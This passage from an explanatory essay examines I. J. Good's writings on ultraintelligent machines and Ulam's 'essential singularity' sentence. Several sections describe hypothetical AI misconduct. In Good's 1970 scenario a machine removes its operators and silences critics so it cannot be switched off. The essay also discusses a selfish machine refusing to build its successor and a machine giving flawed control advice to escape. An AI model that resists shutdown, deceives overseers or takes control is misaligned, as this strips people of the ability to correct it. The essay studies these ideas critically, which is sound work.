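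The theory explains a good deal, but Good had little evidence for it. Penfield had found that electrical stimulation of a small area of the cortex could block part of a patient's vocabulary. Good argued only that this did not contradict the idea that memories are spread over so many neurons, though it might seem to count against it. He conceded that Milner's rival explanation of short-term memory might be sufficient without subassemblies. Milner proposed that when an assembly stimulates neurons without making them fire, they remain easy to fire for a few seconds. Good also said that the theory needed theorems showing that one cortex could hold a very large number of distinct assemblies. If nobody could prove them, he suggested an experiment on an artificial network with the proportions of the cortex, 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across.

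### What a machine would need meaning for

People often remember for years what someone told them but not how the person worded it. Good thought the reason was economy. Suppose each statement can be worded in a hundred ways. A brain that stores every wording separately needs a hundred times as much room for the statements as one that stores the meaning. Linking two statements takes 10,000 associations between wordings (100 × 100) but only one between meanings. The figure of a hundred was a pure guess, but any similar number gives a large saving, and a machine would benefit as much as a person.

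In the theory, the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves active, which affect what the listener thinks next. Good suggested measuring this meaning with the weight of evidence. Each assembly that might fire next gets a score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities: that it fires if the listener hears the statement, and that it fires if the listener hears the statement denied. Suppose the chance that someone next thinks of an oven glove is 20 percent if they hear that a pan is hot, and 2 percent if they hear that it is not. The ratio is 10, so that thought scores 10 decibans. The meaning is the full list of these scores, for every possible next thought and every state of mind. Good compared hearing the statement with hearing it denied, rather than with hearing nothing, because the latter comparison would depend on how far the listener already believed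 the statement.

Nobody could write such a list down, and Good did not expect the builders to try. He considered the alternative of inventing a "canonical language" that reduces every statement to one standard form, but he thought this would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, "or perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" A network could learn meanings from reward and punishment, as a child does, without anyone first solving the problems of semantics.

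The machine would also have to connect words it had never heard together. Good pointed out that people see at once that "ferry" goes with "fare", as "bus" does, even if they have never put the two words together. He thought that "ferry" and "bus" come to share an assembly because they occur with many of the same other words, and that the word "vehicle" helps this assembly to form. He said that ensuring this would happen in an artificial network was one of the most vital problems in the design, but he did not solve it.

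### Estimates of cost and date

Good gave a date, or at least a period, in each of four papers. The things he was predicting were not quite the same.

| Written | Prediction | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) | $100 million for a machine good enough to design a better one |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | Very high, because the cortex has some 10 billion neurons |
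| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century | $100 billion to simulate a whole brain at $10 a neuron |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within a few decades | – |

Good meant the 1959 estimate to apply only if people built the brain within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. His main reason for doubt was the number of neurons in the human cortex. In favor, he cited the speed of electronics and the wastefulness of evolution. These are reasons to think that people could build an artificial brain, but they don't support an estimate of 20 years over one of 50. In 1962 Good introduced the year 1978 with the words "For what it is worth" and added that he might have overestimated the cost, because electronic components would be so much faster than neurons. His dates became vaguer after that. Good (1970), in *Some future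 social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, of which five had not yet arrived, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would come within a few decades.

Good's 1965 paper considered the machine's value as well as its cost. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, or a million times that amount, though he granted that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes to build it, which is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. He added that even this sum might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

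A millikeynes would have bought only 28 million artificial neurons at $10 each, about half of one percent of the number in the cortex. Good supposed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be as easy to educate to ultraintelligence as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. But a billion components would still cost $10 billion at $10 each, so he also needed components to become far cheaper. He hoped that by 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants.

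### How the estimates fared

Good's dates were wrong. Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 or by the end of the century, and the "few decades" he gave in 1970 have passed on any ordinary reading. Virginia Tech reissued three pages of the 1965 paper in 2005, and Good's abstract still predicted that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

That part of the forecast has held up much better. As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are very large artificial neural networks that companies train on digital computers. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. No publicly known system yet meets Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. But his more modest forecast of 1959,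 a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, has arguably come true already.

Good was too optimistic about hardware. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors first reached that speed in 2000. He also had no effective way to train a large network. His rule strengthens a connection that has helped a neuron to fire, but it does not work out how much that connection contributed to a right or wrong answer. Modern training calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce that error. Engineers did not need radio links between neurons, a central control modelled on the old brain, or a settled theory of how the brain stores meaning.

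Good's approach to recall is the part of his plan that most resembles present systems. He asked which word is most probable given the words before it, although he left out syntax to keep the problem manageable. Developers now train language models to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and the networks learn from this which words have similar uses, as Good hoped his would with "ferry" and "bus". He also correctly expected such a network to have access to an ordinary computer and a large store of documents. Many current systems run programs and search for documents as they work.

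Good thought that most of the work lay in matching what animals can do, and that language and science would come fairly easily afterward. But language models learned to write and do mathematics mainly from text, without first learning to move around and perceive the world as a lizard does. Good may still have been right that the animal abilities are harder to build.

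## Good on keeping the machine under control

Good's first published account of the intelligence explosion included a warning that people who quote him usually leave out. In his 1959 IBM paper, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or "to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

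Good did not explain how anyone would do this. Under his definition of learning, experience changes the learner's procedure but not its aim, which may explain why he thought it was feasible. A machine that learned this way could become far cleverer and keep its original aim, so its makers would have to choose the right aim only once.

But the machine Good expected people to build fits this definition badly. It would be a network that learns from reward and punishment, so nobody would write down its aim. The trainer would reward certain responses, and the machine would develop whatever tendencies those rewards produced. Good also wanted the machine to reward itself when it found a better way of classifying its experiences, much as a child takes pleasure in understanding something. That would give it at least one aim unrelated to serving people.

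The aim would also have to survive each round of design, because each machine would set its successor's aim. If each machine had a 99 percent chance of passing the aim on intact, the chance of it surviving 50 generations would be only about 60 percent. A machine that really aimed to serve people would presumably take care to pass that aim on, and might do so better than people could, but Good did not discuss the problem.

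### Motives, selfishness and the United Nations

By 1962 Good thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were "properly 'motivated'". Such suggestions would be needed because the machines would themselves cause overpopulation, as disease disappeared, and unemployment, as the robots they designed took over people's work. The robots would take orders from people, but the robots' "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. Good did not mention that the main machines could then overrule those orders.

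Good expected people to accept the machines' advice if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". People would then have an effective *deus ex machina*, the term for a god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot.

Good anticipated the objection that machines cannot be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile example is enough to answer the objection, because a missile corrects its course toward the target whether or not it feels anything. The example is less reassuring about control, since a missile pursues the wrong target just as persistently as the right one.

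In 1965 Good listed two ethical problems about the treatment of machines: whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical artificial neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. A machine that could suffer and expected its owners to dismantle it would have a reason to resist them, though Good did not connect these questions with control.

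Good came closest to describing such a machine in 1962, when he wrote about a selfish machine that refuses to design its own replacement. He returned to the problem in 1965, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it feared losing its job. His remedy was still to let the machine improve itself, "out of all recognition" if necessary, by acquiring new equipment.

Good treated a machine's selfishness only as a possible obstacle to the explosion. But a machine that puts its own position above its makers' request does not aim to serve them, so it has already failed the test he set in 1959. His remedy would restart the explosion by giving more equipment to a machine that people have good reason not to trust. An unselfish machine might also refuse to build a successor if it could not be sure that the successor would share its aim. In that case, its makers should ask why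 it refused before looking for a way around the refusal.

In 1962 Good also worried that several machines might come into conflict. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

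He was partly joking, but the plan has a real difficulty. In Good's account, the machines agree to the merger, not the American and Russian governments. If the machines can merge without permission, neither government controls its own machine any longer, and it is hard to see how the United Nations would gain control of the combined one. The machines would also have to have the same aim, or at least prefer a compromise to a contest. They might well agree if each aimed to serve human beings, but they would have less reason to if they were built to serve rival governments.

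### The docility proviso

The 1965 paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good gave little argument for this. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems it created. He also mentioned that the human race might become redundant.

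The documentary filmmaker James Barrat thinks the opening reflects the dangers of the time. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, he mentions the nuclear arms race, the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy, among other things. The missile crisis fits, since it took place in October 1962, the same month as the Los Angeles talk that Good worked into the paper. Kennedy's death fits less well, because Good had finished his first draft seven months earlier.

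The word "early" is hard to reconcile with Good's advice of 1959, when he wanted to lengthen the transition period so that people could adapt. Someone could want both an early start and a slow transition, but if survival depends on having the machine soon, every year spent adapting adds to the risk. Good did not say how to weigh that risk against the benefit of more time to adapt.

Good's estimate of the machine's value leaves out the same question. He put the value at a billion times the most he thought anyone would spend on the machine, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. But he had also called the sign of that value uncertain. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the project is worthwhile only if the chance of a good outcome exceeds the chance of a bad one by more than one in a billion. The decision then depends almost entirely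 on which outcome is more likely, and Good gave no probability for either.

The best-known condition comes at the end of the passage on the intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that people who quote the passage almost always omit this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence. Good himself left out the proviso when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

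The proviso looks circular. People want a method of control in case the machine turns out not to be docile, but the method is supposed to come from the machine, which will give them a sound one only if it is docile. In that case they don't yet need the method. If the machine isn't docile, it may refuse to answer or give them a method that doesn't work, and they may not be able to tell that the method is flawed because the machine is far cleverer than they are.

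Good's proviso can be read more charitably, as a condition for his claim that the machine would be the last invention people *need* to make. If the machine will not explain how to control it, people have to invent a method of control themselves, so the machine is not the last invention they need. On this reading, Good was not promising that the machine would cooperate.

A docile machine's advice might also be useful. The machine might not stay docile as it went on learning, acquiring equipment and designing successors. While it was still cooperative, people could ask it how to keep it and its successors that way. They would need one period of honest cooperation to get advice they could use to secure its cooperation later.

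It also helps that people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 times 97 is right. A method of control is much harder to check, because it has to keep working in untested situations. A machine trying to escape could propose a method with a flaw that people would not notice.

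On either reading, the first machine's docility has to come from somewhere else. Good's best candidate was his plan to bring the machine up like a child. He wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. "Docile" once meant teachable, and Good may also have had that sense in mind. The proviso would then describe a pupil that outgrows its teacher and remains helpful. Some children do remain helpful, but Good gave no reason to expect this of a machine. Vinge went further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

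### Why switching off the power might not work

Good returned to the dangers in his 1970 paper *Some future social repercussions of computers*. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk who used the screen name lukeprog, quotes it at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. In the quoted passages, Good discusses the proposal that people should be ready to switch off the machine's power supply.

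Turing had already raised this proposal in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him imagining people keeping machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing added that even then, people as a species should feel "greatly humbled", but he did not consider whether the method would work.

Good thought that human control of the machine might fail, and described how. The machine could first recommend that its operators be well paid, and that they be older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, so that no human was left at the switch. It could have its opponents, the "neo-Luddites", ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

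In the early stages the machine needs no force, because people accept its advice. Good had welcomed this kind of influence in 1962, when he hoped people would take political suggestions from a machine in an impressive box. In 1970 he saw that a machine could use the same influence to remove the people who were supposed to control it. This also makes the docility proviso harder to rely on, because the machine advising people on how to control it would also be advising them on whom to hire.

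The story assumes that the machine wants to stay switched on, and Good did not say why it would. A selfish machine like the one he described in 1962 would want to, and so might a machine with the aim of serving people, since it could not serve anyone while switched off. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison fits in that voters also have to judge motives from behavior, but voters can usually understand what a politician is doing and can choose again at the next election.

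Good argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences, "good or bad", would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them. He proposed an association to do this, and hoped that by 1980 people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly. He wrote that this was his main reason for raising the subject. His paper's abstract also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries, which sounds similar to the United Nations oracle but more modest.

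The discussion he hoped for seems not to have taken place by 1980. The timeline lukeprog compiled, which he says is incomplete, has only two entries between Good's paper and that year. One is a novel about a program that spreads from computer to computer. The other is a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, who repeated Good's sentence about survival almost word for word, changing "depends" to "may depend", and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant.

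Good also considered what would happen if the machines took over and people died out. The society of machines would go on in a complex and interesting way, he wrote, but there might be nobody there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, it would be "only a zombie world", and he put its utility at zero. He preferred that world to many human societies, which he thought had a negative utility because most of their members lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

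Good was right that zero is more than a negative number, but he was comparing the zombie world with some of the worst human societies. The zombie world is worse than a society in which most people's lives are worth living. Its value is also zero only if machines cannot be conscious, a question Good had left open in 1962 and 1965. If they can be conscious, a world of machines might be much better or much worse than zero.

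### Ethical machines and a film

In a 1982 paper, Good asked whether people had to solve the underlying philosophical problems before they could design an adequate ethical machine. Philosophers had worked on these problems for 2,500 years, he wrote, and the problems were still "nowhere near solution". He thought another approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them.

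The difficulty Good raised applies to his own advice of 1959, when he wrote as if everyone knew what it meant for a machine to have the aim of serving human beings. Giving a machine that aim requires some idea of what serves people, and people disagree about that. A machine could serve someone by doing what they ask, by making them happy, or by giving them what they would want if they knew more, and these can conflict.

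Good's proposal resembles the docility proviso, since in both cases people build the machine first and then ask it for something they needed before building it. The proposal requires less of the machine in one way, because a machine could do moral philosophy well without being good, as long as it was honest about its results. But those results are harder to check. People can run trials of a method of control, even if a clever machine could cheat in them, whereas there is no agreed test for a correct theory of ethics. If the machine's answer surprised people, they would not know whether it had discovered something or made a mistake. Good wrote only that the approach "cannot be ruled out".

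Good also advised the director Stanley Kubrick in connection with *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to Cox. Cox does not record what advice he gave, so it is unclear whether it was related to Good's remarks on the power supply two years later. The film's spaceship computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it, and the survivor then shuts it down. The machine in Good's paper instead begins by making sure that nobody will want to switch it off.

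### The note of 1998

Late in life Good apparently came to expect the worse of his two outcomes. The evidence is a short passage in a biographical note that Barrat obtained after Good's death in 2009. Barrat had gone to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to Good's friends, including Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant since 1980. When Barrat asked whether Good ever discussed the intelligence explosion, she said he had changed his mind about it, but she needed to look through his papers before she could say more.

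On the last day of the visit, Pendleton remembered that the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for engineers, had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and asked him for a biography. He submitted one, written playfully in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat thinks Pendleton was probably the only person who knew it existed.

In the note, Good quotes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and says he wrote it during the Cold War. He now "suspects" that the right word was "extinction", not "survival". In his view, rivalry between countries makes it impossible for people to stop a takeover by the machines, and he compares people to lemmings.

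These are Good's own written words, so they are better evidence than a friend's memory of a conversation. Pendleton's memory gives them some support, since she told Barrat about the change before she found the note, but she may only have been remembering the note. Barrat quotes no other statement by Good to the same effect. Virginia Tech's 2005 reprint of part of the 1965 paper still opens with the sentence about survival, but reprints normally keep the original wording, so this is poor evidence that Good had changed his mind back.

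Good leaves most of his argument unchanged in the note. He does not withdraw the claim that machines would design better machines, and his fear that they will take over makes more sense if he still believed it. He had also mentioned the danger long before, writing of extermination in 1959, redundancy in 1965 and a takeover in 1970. Barrat saw the note as a "U-turn" because he had grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. To someone who had read the 1959 and 1970 papers, it would have looked more like Good had changed his estimate of how likely the danger was.

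Good's view of what people could do about it changed more. In his earlier papers he usually suggested a remedy, such as the right aim, the United Nations, a docile machine or an association. In 1998 he writes that people *cannot* prevent a takeover, a much firmer claim than his "suspects" about extinction. He gives international competition as the reason but doesn't explain how it works. Presumably he meant that no country would hold back while its rivals went ahead, even if all of them saw the danger. In 1962 he had hoped that the American and Russian machines would settle their rivalry by merging, but that could help only after both countries had built them.

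Good ended the passage by quoting another line from the 1965 paper, "probably Man will construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image." The line originally came just after his refusal to guess how later machines would work, but in 1998 he put it directly after the remark about lemmings. He may have meant that the machine would share its makers' faults.

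## What Ulam wrote and what the sentence can mean

Good wrote several accounts of the intelligence explosion over decades, but Ulam mentioned the "essential singularity" in only one sentence. It appears in his obituary of von Neumann, which is more than forty pages long and mostly about mathematics. Ulam did not define the phrase, so readers have to infer its meaning from the wording, the rest of the obituary and what von Neumann wrote about technology.

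### The sentence and its setting

The sentence appears in Ulam's description of von Neumann's character. Ulam has just mentioned his friend's love of gossip, his caution in judging other scientists and his lack of confidence beside mathematicians who seemed to reach new truths by intuition. Von Neumann also worried that people might come to value abstract science less, and Ulam quotes him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change" and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future."

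Ulam's next sentence has no quotation marks in the original. He writes that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. This "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

The wording is therefore Ulam's, and he does not say whether he or von Neumann came up with the term "essential singularity". Vinge wrote that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann. Smith makes the same point in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* about an article that credited the words to von Neumann.

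Ulam's sentence may not even be a paraphrase of the conversation. It switches from past to present tense, where the conversation "centered" on technology but the progress "gives" an appearance. If Ulam had only been reporting what the two men said, "gave" would have been more natural. The second half of the sentence may be his own comment, written in 1957, on a subject they had once discussed. Or he may have been careless about tenses, since he wrote the draft in a hurry.

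Ulam had time to reconsider. He sent the draft to Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor, and asked what he should leave out or add. The Institute's archives hold the letters and the draft (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he liked how the article moved between the intimate and the formal, and that he "would not change a word".

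Ulam changed quite a few words anyway. For example, he changed "divination of new truths" to "intuition of new truths" in the paragraph before the singularity sentence. But he printed that sentence exactly as he had drafted it, so he was apparently content with it. Oppenheimer praised the whole article without mentioning the sentence, so his letter is not evidence that he had heard von Neumann say anything similar.

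### What "technology" included

The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although Ulam discusses computers at length elsewhere in the obituary. On page 35 he ranks von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata among von Neumann's most fertile ideas. He does not recall his conversation with von Neumann there, though it would have been a natural place to do so, especially as von Neumann had argued that automata above a certain complexity could build others more complex than themselves.

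Ulam comes much closer to it on page 39, where he discusses nuclear energy. He writes that von Neumann "strongly believed" the release of nuclear energy would change human society more profoundly than any technological discovery "in the previous history of the race". The phrase "history of the race" also appears in the singularity sentence. Ulam adds that von Neumann, as a very young man, had already expected nuclear energy to become available in his lifetime and to "change the order of human activities". This is close to saying that human affairs could not continue as we know them.

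This early belief also makes the conversation hard to date. Its subject suits the 1950s, by which time both men had worked on hydrogen bombs, but von Neumann could have talked about a technological upheaval at any time in their friendship.

The weather is another candidate. Ulam writes on page 30 that von Neumann expected computers and a better understanding of the atmosphere to make it possible to predict the weather and later, perhaps, to control the climate. In this scenario, computers would solve the equations and people would decide what to do with the results.

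In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1983)*, Ulam told the writer Richard Rhodes more about these discussions. Rhodes asked why von Neumann and Teller had talked about changing the weather at a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb, and whether this was an extension of the weapons work. Ulam said it was not. He remembered a similar discussion with the physicist Enrico Fermi about whether the Gulf Stream was stable, or whether a small disturbance could alter economic conditions across the world. He called these "idle questions". The conversation in the obituary may also have been speculation between friends that neither meant as a forecast.

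### "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann (1955) set out his own views in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for the business magazine *Fortune* in June 1955. According to The Free Press, the magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, under the title "The Fabulous Future", and his contribution stood out. The essay begins by announcing a crisis.

Von Neumann traces the crisis back to the industrial revolution, which had brought cheaper energy, easier control of human activity and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. In his view, people had mostly used this power to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. Armies, businesses and states therefore grew. This growth had absorbed the tensions that technology created,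 but only while there was still room to expand, and by 1955 the scale of these organizations was nearly that of the earth.

The military felt the effects first. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat, and since 1945 aircraft and nuclear weapons had made every country, including Russia, too small. A minor invention in nuclear weapons might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

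Von Neumann then looked ahead to 1980 and wrote that within a few decades energy might be free, "just like the unmetered air". Automatic machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or week, and he expected people to use them for industrial control and economic planning. He called the total progress in control and communication "explosive", the adjective Good would use in 1962 to describe science. But the machines in the essay carry out "preplanned actions", and von Neumann did not suggest that they would outthink people or design their own successors.

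He gave more space to the climate. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa might have cooled the world by six degrees if it had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People could melt ice fields by covering them with a very thin layer of colored matter so that they reflected less sunlight, and this would cost about as much as building a railway system. The hard part was predicting the results. He thought that such intervention would probably come within a few decades and would tie nations together more closely than the threat of nuclear war had.

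Von Neumann thought that banning the dangerous technologies would fail, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to keep military science apart from the open kind, and their secrets lasted perhaps five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, and countries would have to settle their disputes before any authority strong enough to enforce it could exist. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that people would keep fearing it once their memories of the last one faded.

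That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", with no general remedy. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure". He thought the political and social effects of new technology were impossible to predict and most first guesses about them were wrong. His most hopeful observation was that humanity had passed similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble".

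Like Ulam's sentence, von Neumann's essay describes accelerating technology, a coming change in the way people live, and an outcome that "nobody can say". It is the best available guide to what he would have meant by technology in such a conversation, and it suggests he meant energy, weapons, communications, automation and climate control together. But the essay does not contain the word "singularity", and its central difficulty differs from Good's. Von Neumann thought that human reaction times set the pace of most activities, whereas in Good's argument machines take over the design work and the human pace stops mattering.

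Ulam seems to have known von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, and his use of it is a reason for caution about his account of the conversation. On page 30 of the obituary, he writes that von Neumann speculated about using nuclear energy to change the circulation of the atmosphere, and he quotes "the great globe itself", a phrase from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. Von Neumann uses the phrase twice in the essay, but he applies it to technology in general, and his method for changing the climate is colored matter, not nuclear energy. If Ulam was referring to this essay, he combined separate points from a text he could have looked up, so he may have done the same with a conversation he had to remember.

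### Poles and essential singularities

"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Each complex number corresponds to a point on a plane. Ordinary numbers lie on a horizontal line through zero, and multiples of *i*, the square root of −1, lie on a vertical one. A variable *z* can therefore approach zero from any direction, not only from the left or the right.

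A singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. One simple kind is a pole, where the size of the function goes to infinity as the point is approached from any direction. The function 1/*z* has a pole at zero. Its size is 10 at any point 0.1 from zero, and 100 at any point 0.01 from zero.

At an essential singularity, the function neither settles to a finite value nor goes to infinity from every direction. The standard example is exp(1/*z*), which means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/*z*. What happens near zero depends on the direction:

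| Approach to zero | Value at distance 0.1 | Value at distance 0.01 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ | Goes to infinity |
| From the left | about 0.000045 | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Goes to zero |
| From above | a point on a circle of radius 1 | another point on the same circle | Goes round the circle forever |

The last row follows from setting *z* = *iy*, where *y* is a small positive number. Then exp(1/*z*) equals cos(1/*y*) − *i* sin(1/*y*), which always has size 1. As *y* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the value goes round the unit circle about 14 times, and it keeps turning faster as *y* approaches 0.

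A singularity at *z* = 0 is called "essential" when multiplying by a power of *z* cannot remove it. Multiplying 1/*z* by *z* gives 1, which removes the pole. But exp(1/*z*) is the sum 1 + 1/*z* + 1/(2*z*²) + 1/(6*z*³) + …, which contains every negative power of *z*. Multiplying it by any positive power of *z* still leaves infinitely many negative powers.

The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For exp(1/*z*) the exception is zero. The function equals 1, for instance, whenever *z* = 1/(2π*ik*) for a nonzero whole number *k*, and these points approach zero as *k* grows. So someone who knows only that *z* is extremely close to zero knows almost nothing about the function's value.

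### Analytic continuation

Ulam used another term from complex analysis on the next page, where he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". History was von Neumann's main interest after science, and he knew it in detail, down to the anecdotes in Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*.

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first defined. The sum 1 + *z* + *z*² + *z*³ + … equals 1/(1 − *z*) when the size of *z* is less than 1. At *z* = ½, both give 2. At *z* = 2, the sum's running totals (1, 3, 7, 15) grow without limit, but the formula gives −1. There is no other well-behaved way to extend the function across the plane to that point. In this sense, the function's values in one small region determine its values everywhere it can be extended this way.

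In Ulam's comparison, von Neumann knew the past in detail and extended it into the future, as if history could continue in only one way consistent with what had already happened. Ulam thought von Neumann had been mostly right about the political events that led to the Second World War and about its military course. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suggested that von Neumann might have taken too purely rational a view of events, possibly because of his work on game theory.

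Ulam did not connect this passage with the singularity sentence a page earlier, though a reader could. The sum in the example stops converging at a distance of 1 from zero because 1/(1 − *z*) has a pole, a kind of singularity, at *z* = 1. By analogy, a singularity in history would be the point beyond which even someone with von Neumann's knowledge could not predict the future by extending the past. But when Ulam explained why one of von Neumann's forecasts had failed, he blamed the forecaster and did not say that history had become unpredictable.

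### Ulam's later remarks

Ulam often talked about von Neumann in later life, but he apparently never explained the phrase. He had a good opportunity in January 1974, when the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota questioned him at length. In the University of St Andrews' *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, he says that von Neumann's most important work was his late work on automata, the brain, computing and fluid dynamics. He regrets that von Neumann did not live to see how computers had "revolutionised everything", but he does not mention a singularity.

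Ulam's memory was not always reliable by the 1970s. He told Rota that the president had set up von Neumann's committee on long-range missiles after Sputnik, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, eight months after von Neumann died. Ulam wrote the obituary within a year of the death, so it is better evidence of the conversation than anything he might have said later.

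Ulam came close to the subject again in *Reflections of the Polish Masters* (Feigenbaum, 1982), an interview with him and his fellow mathematician Mark Kac. Ulam remarked that their lives covered almost two percent of recorded history, and called this "a strange and very terrifying thought". He said that things had changed in many ways, "not only in technology but in attitudes". Of his later remarks, these are probably the closest to the 1958 sentence, because they are also about how quickly human life can change. But he was frightened by how short recorded history is, and he did not say that anything was about to end.

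In the same interview, Ulam called computers "a marvelous tool" and said there was no reason to fear them. He thought they might have "some eventual super effect" on mathematics, with mathematicians outlining whole theories and leaving the individual theorems to computers or students. He described this as a change in how people do mathematics, not as a break in human history.

### Four ways to read the sentence

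Technological progress can accelerate forever without its rate becoming infinite, although "ever accelerating" suggests that kind of runaway speed. In *Defense in Atomic War*, an article from about the time of the *Fortune* essay, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which makes a thousandfold increase in ten years. At that rate, each year's gain is twice the one before, but capacity is still finite at every date.

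A quantity can reach infinity at a definite date only if its doublings come faster and faster. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up. The simplest formula for it is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time and *T* the date of the blow-up. This formula has a pole at *T*, not an essential singularity, so Ulam's term, taken literally, is the wrong one for runaway speed. The function exp(1/*z*), which has an essential singularity at zero, even shrinks to zero as *z* approaches zero from the left. Ulam's text supports acceleration but not an infinite rate.

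The mathematics fits a failure of prediction much better. Near an essential singularity, a function can take almost any value, and von Neumann thought that nobody could foresee the effects of new technology on society. Vinge later used "singularity" in this sense. But Ulam wrote that human affairs "could not continue", which is a claim about what would happen to them, not about what people can know. Unpredictability might well follow, since people have little experience to go on once their way of life has ended, but the reader has to infer this.

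Ulam may not have intended the mathematics so exactly. History is not a function of a complex variable, and he did not say what quantity was supposed to become singular. Time also runs along a single line, so a singularity in it can be approached from only one direction. On a plane, one can go around an isolated singularity, and the function continues beyond it, as exp(1/*z*) does on the far side of zero. If Ulam had wanted a precise term for a barrier to all continuation, he could have used "natural boundary", which is a curve across which a function cannot be extended at any point. For example, the function *z* + *z*² + *z*⁴ + *z*⁸ + … has a natural boundary on the circle of radius 1 around zero.

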